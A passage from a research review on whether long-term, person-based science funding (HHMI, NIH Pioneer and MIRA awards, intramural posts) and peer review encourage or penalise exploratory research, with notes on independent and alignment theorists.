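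But the lower figure shouldn't be dismissed. If the HHMI investigators were already pulling ahead, the plain estimate would be too high, and correcting for the trend should have lowered it. Instead, the weighting more than doubled it. One possible reason is luck, as in the fund-manager example. Weighting favours controls with unusually good records, some of those records are partly due to luck, and the lucky controls then fall back. The plain estimate doesn't select controls in this way. Neither figure is clearly right, and both could be too high. The size of the effect is much less certain than the 96% figure alone suggests.

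### Money, prestige and trainees

Even if HHMI's choice of people explained none of the difference, freedom might not explain all of it, because the appointment brought several other benefits. The most obvious is money for equipment and research that a scientist would otherwise have to fund with grants.

HHMI's money partly replaced NIH funding. Its investigators had 35% more NIH funding than the controls before their appointment but 18% less over their whole careers, so they must have received much less from NIH afterwards. Their net gain was therefore smaller than HHMI's budget suggests, but they were very likely still better funded overall, because those totals exclude HHMI's own money.

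If extra money had simply let the investigators do more of the same research, hits and flops would both have risen by about 39%, as total output did. Flops rose by about that much, but on the preferred estimate hits rose much more, which is the best reason to think that something besides the size of the budget mattered. On the plain estimate, hits rose by 43%. If total output also rose by around 39% on that estimate, the extra volume would explain nearly all of the increase in hits.

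Prestige could raise citations without any change in the research. To study this, Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang later looked at papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. The appointment can't have improved those papers, so any extra citations must have come from the author's new status. The researchers found a small, brief boost. Grant reported in *The Scientist* that the papers received 12% more citations than expected, based on a comparison of more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators with an equal number by other scientists. The boost was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status at the time of appointment.

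A 12% boost in citations could raise the number of papers in the top 1% by more than 12%, because it lifts some over the threshold. Among heavily cited papers, the number above a given citation level falls roughly with the square of that level, so raising every count by 12% would put about 25% more papers over a fixed threshold (1.12² ≈ 1.25). This estimate is rough. Papers published after the appointment have the new status from the start and might gain more, while a short-lived boost would fade long before the citations were counted. Still, prestige could account for a meaningful part of a 43% effect and a smaller part of a 96% one. It can't explain the flops, since a prestigious author's weaker papers should also attract more citations, so fewer should fall below the old minimum.

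Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the experiments, and HHMI investigators trained almost five times as many future prize winners per head as the controls did. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that trainees with a taste for exploration may seek out HHMI laboratories. If so, HHMI's money and freedom would affect a laboratory's output even if the investigator behaved exactly as before. The effect would partly be a transfer, though, because those trainees would have done good work elsewhere. If HHMI doubled in size, the supply of outstanding postdocs would not double. Azoulay has said that it isn't clear how well the HHMI model would scale.

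The paper considers it less likely that the investigators had self-selected in the same way, because scientists couldn't nominate themselves. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have chosen their nominees accordingly. Scientists now apply to HHMI directly, so a repeat of the study with recent cohorts would also have to account for self-selection.

HHMI investigators also meet one another at the institute's scientific meetings, where they may pick up ideas and collaborators. The controls had no such meetings, so any benefit from attending would appear in the results as part of the HHMI effect.

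### How much freedom and how much time?

The HHMI investigators in the study had five-year terms, but they told the economists that the first review was rather lax and that reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had taken on new projects with uncertain payoffs. The renewal decisions support this account, since an investigator's performance mattered much more at the second review than at the first. A new appointee therefore had about ten years before results weighed heavily on renewal, followed by the two-year phase-out if renewal was denied. Nintil gives the median length of support as 16 years.

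This is close to the optimal policy in Manso's model, which forgives early failure and rewards later success. But reviewers who look for new and uncertain projects put some pressure on investigators to start them, so scientists weren't simply left alone. An investigator who used the freedom to refine an old technique might have had an awkward first review. Ricón repeats a second-hand story about an investigator who quit after HHMI pushed him towards newer and fancier tools than he thought his research needed. One anecdote proves little, but HHMI did expect the scientists in the study to explore, so the study can't show what they would have done without that expectation.

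The three-year R01 cycle that Azoulay and colleagues described as typical is no longer typical. Ricón found that fewer than 10% of R01s run for three years or less, and that such short awards were already uncommon by 2011. He attributes the discrepancy to Azoulay and colleagues' pooling of grants from 1960 to 2002. The three-year figure may still describe the controls' experience fairly well, since much of their careers fell within those years.

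HHMI's terms have lengthened too, so if the older R01s did last three years, a single HHMI award was about two years longer than an R01 in both periods. The two funders have always differed more in how likely they are to renew an award. A funder that copied HHMI's seven-year term but ended most awards after one term would leave out what may be the most important part of HHMI's approach.

The study can't separate the effects of the different parts of HHMI's package, because every investigator received all of them. In their review, revised in January 2026, Franzoni and Veugelers still consider it unclear whether the results come from how HHMI selects people or from other features, such as its longer awards and its willingness to appoint people without preliminary results and to wait for early results. They note that Azoulay and colleagues pointed out this limitation themselves.

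Ricón accepts that HHMI investigators were more accomplished than the controls and that HHMI can identify such people, but doubts that the study shows much about what the award itself caused. In a later post on Nintil, he described the evidence for this kind of award as not very strong. That seems slightly too harsh, because the HHMI investigators changed topics more than the controls did and published more flops despite their better records. If HHMI had simply picked the best scientists and they had carried on as before, we would expect neither result. It is reasonable to conclude that the award as a whole led these scientists to explore somewhat more and to produce more important papers. The size of this effect and the contribution of each part of the award are unknown.

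To separate the effects of selection, freedom and time, a funder would have to vary them one at a time. Choosing by lottery among equally promising finalists would remove the selection effect. Giving some of the winners the same budget for a fixed project would isolate the effect of freedom, and giving others the same freedom for three years instead of seven would isolate the effect of time. Ricón ends his review by urging funders to use this sort of explicit randomisation. Without it, researchers have to look for existing awards that share only some of HHMI's features. One is NIH's Pioneer Award, which offers similar freedom for at most five years. NIH has compared its winners with both R01 holders and HHMI investigators.

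## Do other long-term awards have the same effect?

NIH offers parts of HHMI's package through the Pioneer Award, a much larger programme for basic biologists, and jobs at its own laboratories.

### The Pioneer Award

NIH launched its Director's Pioneer Award in 2004 out of concern that its ordinary grants were too conservative to support risky research. *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program‐DP1* (Anderson, 2013) describes a short application with a five-page essay and three reference letters, but no budget and no requirement for preliminary data. A panel interviews the finalists, and the winners receive $500,000 a year for five years. Unlike HHMI, NIH requires the research to depart substantially from anything the scientist, or anyone else, has done before.

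NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute to evaluate the 35 awards it had made from 2004 to 2006. The evaluators compared the winners with 35 R01 holders who had similar fields, backgrounds, career stages and institutions, and with 39 HHMI investigators from the 2005 competition. They analysed more than 20,000 publications. They also asked 94 experts to rate up to five of each scientist's most important papers for impact and how innovative the approach was, without telling the experts which kind of grant had funded the work.

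| Pioneers compared with | Matched R01 holders | HHMI investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | More per award | Fewer per scientist |
| Papers per dollar | About the same | About the same |
| Rank of journals | Higher | Lower |
| Experts' rating of impact | Higher | Similar |
| Experts' rating of innovativeness | Higher | Similar |

The Pioneer Awards produced more papers per award than the matched R01s, but not noticeably more per dollar, because the R01s cost only about half as much. Even the lead in papers per award may partly reflect which grant each paper was credited to. When the evaluators counted everything the scientists published after their awards, whichever grant had paid for it, the Pioneers were not significantly ahead of the matched R01 holders in either papers or citations. The R01 holders had presumably published some of their work with other money.

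The experts' ratings are better evidence that the award had an effect. The experts rated the Pioneers' papers well above those of the R01 holders on both measures, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for each). But comparing only the best papers favours the larger award. If one grant produces 40 papers and another produces 20 of the same average quality, the best five are the top eighth of the first set but the top quarter of the second. NIH had also picked the Pioneers for proposing something unusual, so some of their extra innovativeness came from selection rather than from the award.

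HHMI investigators published more papers and received more citations than the Pioneers, but they had about 60% more funding ($960,000 compared with $600,000). Per dollar, the two groups were about equal. Anderson thought the remaining differences could be due to money, stability, the people chosen or their fields, but probably not to freedom or the riskiness of the ideas.

The experts rated the two groups similarly, even though HHMI investigators could expect renewal and Pioneers couldn't. This is slight evidence against the view that renewal is essential. Perhaps five years of generous support is enough for a scientist who can go back to ordinary grants afterwards. But the groups were too small for a firm conclusion, and one of the two differences in ratings was close to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

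To examine what else a funder could have done with the money, the evaluators drew 30 random portfolios of R01s from across NIH. Each portfolio cost about as much as the 35 Pioneer Awards together ($87.5 million) and contained between 64 and 100 grants. The portfolios match the awards in total cost but not in scientists or fields, and Anderson acknowledged that either could account for differences in the results.

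Finalists who missed out on the award would be a better comparison group for separating the award's effect from the researcher's ability, because the same panel had interviewed them. The evaluators compared the finalists' citations with the Pioneers' but left the finalists out of the expert ratings, where the Pioneers' advantage over R01 holders was clearest. Even a clear gap between winners and finalists could reflect the panel's good judgement rather than the award's effect.

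### MIRA, a person-based award for most of an institute

HHMI and the Pioneer Award fund a small elite, but the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that supports basic biology, has tried something similar on a much larger scale. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) funds all of a scientist's research in the institute's field through a single grant. In fiscal 2023, MIRA supported 54% of the scientists who held an R01 or equivalent award from NIGMS (Seger 2024, *NIGMS Director Highlights Uptake of MIRA Grant Mechanism, New Resources*). By 2025 the figure was more than 70% (Randolph 2026, *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation*).

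NIH's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA)* lets holders take up new ideas and methods as long as the work stays within the mission of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS). They still need approval for some kinds of research, such as work with human subjects or vertebrate animals. They must generally give up their other NIGMS research grants and spend at least 45% of their research effort on the MIRA. According to FASEB, a federation of biology societies, NIGMS lowered this minimum from 51% in October 2024 in response to complaints.

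MIRA gives scientists only slightly more time than an R01 does. The awards run for up to five years, while most NIGMS R01s ran for four when the programme began, according to Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA*. MIRA mainly offers more freedom and a better chance of renewal. In fiscal 2021, the first year in which MIRA holders could renew, 86% of their applications succeeded, compared with 45% of R01 renewals, according to NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022).

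| Renewal applications, fiscal 2021 | MIRA | R01 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 45% |
| Scientists renewing their first award as an independent investigator | 72% | 33% |
| Established scientists | 94% | 48% |

The 94% comes from an unusually strong group. In its first two years, the programme accepted established scientists only if they held two NIGMS R01s or one worth more than $400,000 a year. But the gap has persisted. FASEB reported that, over a later three-year period, MIRA renewals succeeded at least 78% of the time and R01 renewals at most 44%.

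NIGMS decided in advance to keep the success rate for MIRA renewals above the rate for R01s, as it explained in *MIRA at three years*, an article for the American Society for Cell Biology. The high renewal rate is therefore better understood as one of the award's terms, like its length, and doesn't show that freedom made MIRA holders more productive.

Comparing MIRA's 94% renewal rate with the 48% rate for R01s also overstates MIRA's extra security, because a scientist with only one grant loses more when it ends. If an established scientist has two R01s and the renewal decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%. That leaves a 73% chance of keeping at least one. The fairer comparison is between 94% and 73%, which still makes the MIRA holder much safer. An unsuccessful R01 applicant can also revise the proposal and try again, whereas a MIRA holder can't resubmit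 a failed renewal and has to apply for a new award.

NIGMS's commitment to award holders seems to have weakened as well. Genes to Genomes described an early commitment that NIGMS would generally not end anyone's funding at renewal, though it might reduce their budget. Under the current terms, the grant ends if the renewal fails. Most holders won't be affected, but those whose risky work fails will be, and in Manso's model their treatment determines whether anyone explores.

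MIRA might also help separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money, since its holders don't get much more funding than before. NIGMS (2024) found that the median MIRA budget was consistently higher than the median R01 budget, but a MIRA usually replaces all of a scientist's other NIGMS grants. Scientists who had been receiving more than $400,000 a year generally take a cut of about 12%, while those with small grants tend to gain. The median scientist who switched from R01s to a MIRA in fiscal 2021 got 14% more than before.

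There is little evidence on what MIRA holders do with their freedom. FASEB reported that, in an NIGMS comparison with matched R01 holders, established scientists with a MIRA published significantly more papers a year, and MIRA holders applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH. The Good Science Project, which wants NIH to make more awards of this kind, said that unpublished figures presented by NIGMS director Jon Lorsch in May 2022 showed "slightly higher productivity and citations" for MIRA holders.

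This slight advantage could have arisen because scientists chose whether to apply for a MIRA, because many got a little more money, or because they spent less time writing applications. The time saved would be a real benefit of the award, but not the one its advocates care about most. Counts of papers and citations don't show whether MIRA holders changed direction, tried approaches that failed, or had more of the very best papers. A scientist who explored in the way Manso describes might publish less for several years, so a rise in average output, if anything, suggests that most holders carried on with what was already working.

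The Good Science Project similarly argues that a funder would have to wait perhaps 20 years for unconventional discoveries to appear. It wants NIH to invite randomly chosen scientists to apply for awards like MIRA, and to compare them with scientists who weren't invited. The experiment would need a lot of people because some of those invited wouldn't apply or wouldn't win, but it would avoid comparing scientists who like such awards with those who don't.

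Outside NIGMS, R01s are still the norm, so this experiment would be easier there. From 2019 to 2021, awards of MIRA's type made up less than 3% of NIH projects, and NIGMS issued about four-fifths of them. The neurological institute offers a version that provides up to $750,000 a year for up to eight years. Comparing its holders with MIRA holders could give some evidence on the value of longer funding when both groups have freedom, although neuroscientists and basic biologists may differ for other reasons.

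### Secure jobs in NIH's own laboratories

NIH also employs scientists directly. Senior investigators in its laboratories don't apply for grants, and outside boards instead review their performance, usually every four years. NIH spent about $5 billion on this intramural research in fiscal 2022, compared with $39 billion on extramural research at universities and other institutions.

In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues examined 1,594 intramural and 97,054 extramural projects that NIH funded between 2009 and 2019, and the 621,138 papers that acknowledged them. They counted papers, citations and, as a sign that the research was informing medicine, citations from clinical articles. After adjusting for topic, investigator and collaboration, they found extramural projects produced more papers and citations per dollar, while intramural projects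 produced more clinical citations per dollar. The pattern was the same when they matched each intramural project with the one or four most similar extramural projects.

The extramural advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Universities pay part of the cost of NIH-supported research, and, as Zheng and colleagues note, extramural papers often have other funders too. When they raised the universities' overhead costs by 30% to allow for unrecovered spending, the advantage in papers and citations shrank but remained significant.

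Zheng and colleagues suggest that the clinical result may come from NIH hiring people whose interests match its mission, though they didn't test this. It doesn't seem to come from NIH's own scientists doing more research on humans, because the longest intramural projects were less focused on humans than the longest extramural ones.

This isn't a direct test of freedom, because an employer that hires for its mission and reviews people every four years doesn't quite fund them to follow their curiosity. It does suggest that scientists who no longer need to win the next grant won't necessarily publish more per dollar. They may do more of whatever their employer values. HHMI's early reviewers looked for new and uncertain projects, while NIH wants research that improves health, so the same security could encourage exploration at HHMI and practical medicine at NIH. Average output also can't show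 whether the numbers of hits and flops both rose, as Azoulay and colleagues found at HHMI.

### Who takes more risks with a longer grant?

Comparisons between programmes always involve different people as well as different terms. Myers and Tham avoided this problem in their survey by randomising the terms of hypothetical grants, which ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. The professors could spend every grant on any research they liked. Because this freedom didn't vary, the survey doesn't measure its value.

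The 4,175 professors each picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Of these professors, 61% chose enlarging ongoing projects, 53% pursuing riskier projects, 36% working faster, 33% taking on projects less related to their current work, and 17% making their work more accurate. Because everyone had to pick two, the survey measures how priorities shift, not how much total risk anyone would take.

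Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking across the whole sample, because only tenured professors responded. The gap between them and the rest depends on the proportional change in length. For HHMI's move from five years to seven, the estimates imply that the choice of riskier projects would rise by about 3 percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Doubling the length would widen the gap by about 7 points. These effects are modest for an expensive change, but a funder that supports thousands of people might still think them worthwhile.

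Doubling a grant's length also cut, by about 4 percentage points, the share of professors who would use it to work faster, whether or not they had tenure. So professors without tenure do respond to extra time, but by slowing down rather than taking more risks. The survey can't distinguish whether they would think more carefully or put in less effort.

Being willing to take risks is also somewhat different from exploring new topics. Extra time had no detectable effect on whether professors would move away from their current work, even among those with tenure. Research on the "pivot penalty" shows that papers tend to have less impact when researchers leave a familiar topic, and a few more years of funding may not be enough to make people leave a productive line of work.

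Extra money, if anything, made professors less inclined to explore. A hypothetical grant of $1 million instead of $100,000 raised the share who would enlarge ongoing projects by about 6 percentage points and lowered the share who would move in new directions by about 4. The second result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of effects tested. Myers and Tham suggest that a shortage of suitable postdocs may be the constraint, since a new direction often requires hiring one. If real grants work the same way, HHMI's money is unlikely to be the reason its investigators changed topics more than the controls did.

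These answers have two main weaknesses. Only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, although they had similar grants and publications to those who didn't. More importantly, a professor imagining a ten-year grant may not foresee how it would change their plans. Someone with five secure years might start to notice projects they would never have considered on a three-year grant. The survey is therefore some evidence that one somewhat longer grant does little at first, but weaker evidence that a career of secure funding does little.

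The professors' preferences support the same conclusion, since they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, which is no more than about 7% of the average grant in the survey. Myers and Tham had predicted that professors would care more about time, relative to money, if their work was cheap, if they found it hard to raise money elsewhere, or if they disliked risk, and the answers fitted those predictions. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than what the winners do. If they're right, some of the apparent success of the Pioneer Award and MIRA comes from attracting people who already wanted to work that way.

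### What this means for researchers without a secure post

None of this evidence concerns independent researchers, whose grants may be their entire income. NIH pays MIRA money to institutions, HHMI investigators have laboratories at universities, and everyone in the survey was a professor. On average, the professors drew about $25,000 of their $157,000 salaries from grants and other temporary sources, so around 84% of their pay didn't depend on the next award.

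Independent researchers are most like the untenured professors. Myers and Tham suggest that these professors will be evaluated too soon for a slightly longer grant to matter. Independent researchers face a similar evaluation when they next apply for a grant or a job.

The comparison isn't exact, because an assistant professor works towards a tenure decision that depends heavily on publications. An independent researcher who doesn't want an academic career has no such deadline and might take more risks with extra time. Myers and Tham also found that people value time more when, among other things, their work is inexpensive or they have few other sources of money, and both apply to independent researchers. But professors cared more about a grant's size when they benefited from it personally, for instance because it paid part of their salary, and independent researchers need the money to live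 on.

Security that lasts beyond one award looks most useful for people in this position. Good odds of renewal help, but much less when the awards are short. Someone on one-year grants with MIRA's 86% chance of renewal would have only a 55% chance of being funded for five years in a row (0.86⁴). At the R01's 45%, the chance would be 4%. A single five-year grant guarantees all five years, so a theorist could plan around them from the start.

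Funders rarely make grants of that kind to people who need little money. Myers and Tham looked at about 222,000 grants to major American research institutions between 2000 and 2012 and found that fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. A seven-year grant supporting a theorist at $100,000 a year would fall in that group.

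## Does reviewing proposals screen out exploratory work?

Many scientists believe that peer review, in which other experts judge a proposal, screens out risky ideas, and they point to cases like NIH's rejection of Capecchi's gene-targeting experiments. Economists and sociologists have studied thousands of funding decisions and mostly found a bias against risky proposals, though the effect is often modest and depends on how they define risk.

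### From first score to renewal

At NIH, a committee of scientists called a study section scores each application. The institutes then fund applications in order of score until their money runs out, although an institute's director can make exceptions. Renewals go through the same process. At some other funders, reviewers first score proposals separately and then meet as a panel to choose which to fund.

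Novel work can lose out during review, panel selection or renewal. A reviewer may misjudge an idea that goes beyond what anyone yet knows. A panel may then settle on proposals that nobody dislikes. If three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 7 and 4, the averages are equal, but a panel that wants agreement will choose the first. At renewal, a scientist whose risky project failed has few results to present.

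*Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on individual reviewers at Harvard Medical School. The researchers randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 faculty members, which produced 2,130 evaluations, or about 14 per proposal. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

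Boudreau and colleagues reported in their working paper that a proposal's expected rank fell by 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of extra novelty. The most novel proposals accounted for most of this effect. Random assignment of reviewers rules out harsher reviewers as the explanation, but some of the novel proposals may simply have been worse.

At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, novel proposals were penalised only when the panel met. Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni (2026), as summarised by Franzoni and Veugelers, studied ten years of the foundation's proposals. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panel's discussion, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. The foundation funded 21.4% of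 proposals overall. A panel preference for proposals that reviewers agreed on would explain the gap if novel proposals divided reviewers more.

### Which grants NIH renews

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 terms of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015. They had no access to rejected applications, so they looked at which funded grants NIH renewed (about 45%).

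They used four measures to judge how risky each grant was, based on the papers it produced. The table compares the safest tenth and the riskiest tenth of grants with those in between, after adjusting for differences between scientists, institutions and grants.

| Measure | A grant counts as risky if | Renewal rate, safest tenth | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
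| Extreme outcomes | Its most and least cited papers are far apart in citation rank | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later work cites one of its papers but ignores the sources that paper built on | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Its papers combine topics that the scientist hadn't combined in the previous five years | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points |
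| Standing out | Its papers combine topics that no other grant holder in the same study section and year proposed to combine | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points |

On every measure, the safest grants gained more in renewal rate than the riskiest lost. For disruption, the high renewal rate of the safest tenth accounts for about 80% of the gap. NIH therefore seems to have favoured predictable work more than it penalised extreme risk.

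These are associations, and some could be explained without reviewers being averse to exploratory work. A grant can count as having extreme outcomes because it produced one poor paper, and a reviewer who marks it down for that isn't necessarily objecting to risk. A scientist who has changed topic might prefer to apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, and the data don't distinguish failed renewal applications from renewals that nobody applied for. But the penalty for pivoting was about as large when the original proposal had already announced a move away from the scientist's earlier work, so reviewers weren't simply punishing people for departing from their plans.

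Novelty raised a grant's chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of a grant's topic combinations that had first appeared anywhere in biomedicine within the previous three years. Novel research needn't be risky to carry out. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but their idea was fairly simple to test. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis.

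Funders may also like novelty only up to a point. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues found that panels at a professional service firm gave projects with some novelty a larger share of the money they requested, but selected against very novel ones. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) similarly found that NIH was more likely to fund work based on ideas seven to ten years old than work based on newer or older ones.

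### A funder set up to take risks

One would expect the European Research Council (ERC) to be less cautious, because the European Union created it in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Its grants average about €2 million over five years and fund a topic the applicant proposes. Between 2007 and 2013 it received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

ERC panels first score a short proposal and a CV, and let slightly more than 20% of applicants through. They then read the full proposals alongside reports from outside experts, interview the early-career applicants, and fund about half of those who remain. The ERC's governing council reminds panel members of its mission but leaves the decisions to them. One member publicly advised applicants not to be fooled by the slogan and not to "forget the feasibility aspects".

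Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, studied the decisions from those first seven years. The figures here come from the 2022 version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, which analysed 8,717 applications. The researchers had no access to the proposals, so they measured the novelty of each applicant's papers from the previous five years, using Wang and colleagues' test. This test looks for journals never cited together before, especially ones from distant fields. About 14% of applicants had at least one paper in the top 1% of its field by this measure.

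Applicants with such papers had roughly the same raw success rate as everyone else. The penalty appeared when Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants with similar publication counts, fields, countries and career stages. Converting their coefficients to probabilities gives the following chances of success, assuming a 10% chance for an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a highly cited paper.

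| | No highly novel paper | At least one highly novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| **No paper in the most cited 1%** | 10% | 7% |
| **At least one paper in the most cited 1%** | 20% | 15% |

A record of novel work cut an applicant's chances by about a quarter, even if they also had a highly cited paper. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants and, according to the published article, for those outside the top host institutions. It shrank when Veugelers and colleagues counted papers in the top 5% for novelty instead of the top 1%, so panels were mainly wary of the most novel work.

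The panels could have produced this result without disliking novelty. Highly novel papers take longer to collect citations, appear in less prestigious journals, and get more of their citations from other fields. Panel members with 100 to 200 applications to assess may rely on citation counts and journal names, which would lead them to underrate such papers. But this can't easily explain the whole penalty, because the penalty should then have been larger in the first step, when panels relied more on the CV, and it was about the same in both steps.

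Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the measure captures only one kind of novelty, that many applicants with novel records win grants, and that their success rate is only "slightly lower". Her points about the measure are fair, but a success rate that is lower by a quarter is more than slightly lower. She thinks part of the problem is that proposals spanning several fields need more than one panel to judge them. The ERC has since removed feasibility from the criteria for the first step of evaluation, because its scientific council found that this criterion worked against high-risk projects.

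Another programme meant for adventurous work shows a pattern similar to the ERC's. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin studied a Swiss scheme for collaborative and breakthrough research. Scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply, but evaluators rated them lower on average and they were less likely to win.

### How applicants adapt

Review also affects what people propose, and may do so even if the reviewers are unbiased. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, 78% said they would significantly change their research if funders' demands didn't constrain them.

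Veugelers and colleagues found signs that rejection made early-career researchers more cautious. They compared each applicant's chance of publishing a highly novel paper in the five years before the application and the five years after. For established scientists, winning a grant made no clear difference. For early-career winners, the chance rose relative to that of applicants rejected at the second step. By the study's coefficients, about 60% of this gap came from the rejected applicants publishing less highly novel work and 40% from the winners publishing more.

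Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned what panels reward. Rejected applicants have good reason to care, since about 37% of those turned down for the ERC's starting grants apply again, and 43% of those who reapply succeed. The losers didn't cut back on moderately novel work. The effect wasn't statistically significant in the life sciences or with a different measure of unusual references, so it is less certain than the penalty in selection.

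If rejection makes people cautious, comparing winners with rejected applicants can make a grant seem to encourage exploration even when it changes nothing for the winners. Comparing Pioneer Award winners with unsuccessful finalists would have the same problem. The competition could even reduce exploration overall. The ERC funds about half of those who reach the second step, so roughly one person is rejected for every winner, and in the early-career group, exploration fell more among those rejected than it rose among winners. Some of that decline might have happened anyway as people's careers progressed.

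Language models may now be making proposals more similar to what funders already support. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, collected about 1,600 proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to NIH from two large American universities, and about 131,000 public awards from the two agencies. They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had altered by comparing its wording with abstracts from 2021 and with rewrites of those abstracts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They then measured how much each abstract's text differed from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

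Abstracts with more signs of AI use were closer to recently funded work. Awards at the 75th percentile of estimated AI use were less distinctive than those at the 25th, by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. These comparisons are between different proposals by the same scientist, so the difference isn't just due to conventional scientists using AI more.

At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers per grant, but no detectable increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, AI use had no detectable association with funding or publications. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that this contrast persisted among biomedical proposals alone, so it isn't simply due to the agencies funding different subjects.

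Kellogg Insight describes the AI-assisted ideas as less novel, but the study measured the text of abstracts. A language model can make an abstract look more conventional by replacing a scientist's odd phrasing with standard terms, without changing the experiment. Scientists may also use AI more often for their routine proposals. If the models do steer scientists towards safer ideas, though, NIH's reviewers seem to be rewarding those scientists for it.

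### Would it pay to fund more novel proposals?

Reviewers may be right to penalize novelty, since many unusual proposals are bad and the people proposing them may be overconfident. Reviewers also seem to have some ability to pick good work, although Azoulay and Greenblatt call the evidence mixed. Li and Agha (2015) found that NIH grants with better review scores led to more publications and citations, but Pier and colleagues (2018) found that reviewers of the same NIH applications agreed little with one another.

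Novel papers get more citations on average, even counting those that are rarely cited. But this average may overstate the case for funding more novel research, because it leaves out many failed attempts that were never published. In the chemical research that Foster and colleagues studied, exploratory work failed so often that a researcher could expect better returns from safer work. Society might still gain from the exploratory work, because others can build on its successes or learn from its failures.

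One reason Azoulay and Greenblatt give for thinking NIH was too cautious is that, among the grants it renewed, riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. This is what one would expect if reviewers held risky grants to a higher standard, but the same pattern could arise without any bias. Suppose reviewers renew every grant they expect to be worth at least 5 units, and the safe grants that pass are worth 5 or 6 while the risky ones range from 5 to 10. The risky grants will do better on average even though reviewers applied the same standard. The result for extreme outcomes also reversed after adjusting for how productive the grant had been.

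Their other reason is that the penalty was generally larger for new investigators and in more novel areas of research, where reviewers know least about what a project might achieve. A funder that wanted to learn would take more chances in those cases. This is a good argument for new fields, where even a failure can be informative, but a weaker one for new investigators, because a funder has less reason to trust the judgement of someone it doesn't know.

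The studies provide fairly strong evidence that review favours safer work, but much weaker evidence that funders would get more breakthroughs by correcting this. A funder could test the second claim by supporting some of the novel proposals its panel narrowly rejects, perhaps chosen by lottery, and comparing their results with those of the proposals it narrowly accepts.

Dropping outside review may not be enough to change what gets funded. NSF once let its programme officers make small grants for high-risk research without sending the proposals out for review. Wagner and Alexander (2013) found that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though some of the projects they funded had transformative results.

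### Judging people instead of proposals

Funders don't avoid the bias just by judging a CV instead of a proposal. The ERC study measured the novelty of applicants' records rather than their proposals, and found that panels penalised it. HHMI's selection doesn't seem to have favoured novel records either, since before their appointment its investigators worked on topics about as novel as the controls'.

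A strong reputation seems to help. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, members of the US national academies of sciences and medicine generally faced a smaller penalty for risk, though there were too few for a precise estimate. At the ERC, early-career applicants with novel records were not penalized if they worked at a top institution. Judging people may therefore protect exploration by scientists who are already well known or work at prestigious institutions, but do little for others.

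A clearer advantage of long person-based awards is that they require fewer reviews. Suppose a funder renews 50% of safe grants and 40% of risky ones, roughly the gap for extreme outcomes at NIH. After three renewals, 12.5% of the safe grants and 6.4% of the risky ones are still funded, so a scientist who takes risks is about half as likely to still have funding. With a single review over the same period, the figures are 50% and 40%. A longer wait between reviews also gives novel papers more time to collect citations. Research on tenure also suggests that less frequent review helps. In the studies that Franzoni and Veugelers review, academics depart further from their previous work and produce more novel research once they have tenure.

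None of these studies covers theoretical alignment research, but they give its funders some reason for concern. Novel applicants did worst at the ERC when they had short publication records and no prestigious institution behind them, and independent researchers are often in that position. A funder that dropped written proposals and relied on conventional credentials could end up backing fewer unusual theorists.

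## What do no-strings fellowships do for theorists?

The MacArthur Foundation awards its fellowships without applications or proposals and requires no results from fellows. Reviewers therefore have no plan to mark down, and fellows don't have to worry about renewal. Nobody has shown that this improves fellows' later work. The most informative study for theorists is of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics. Winners published less after receiving it, partly because they moved into unfamiliar subjects.

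### How MacArthur chooses its fellows

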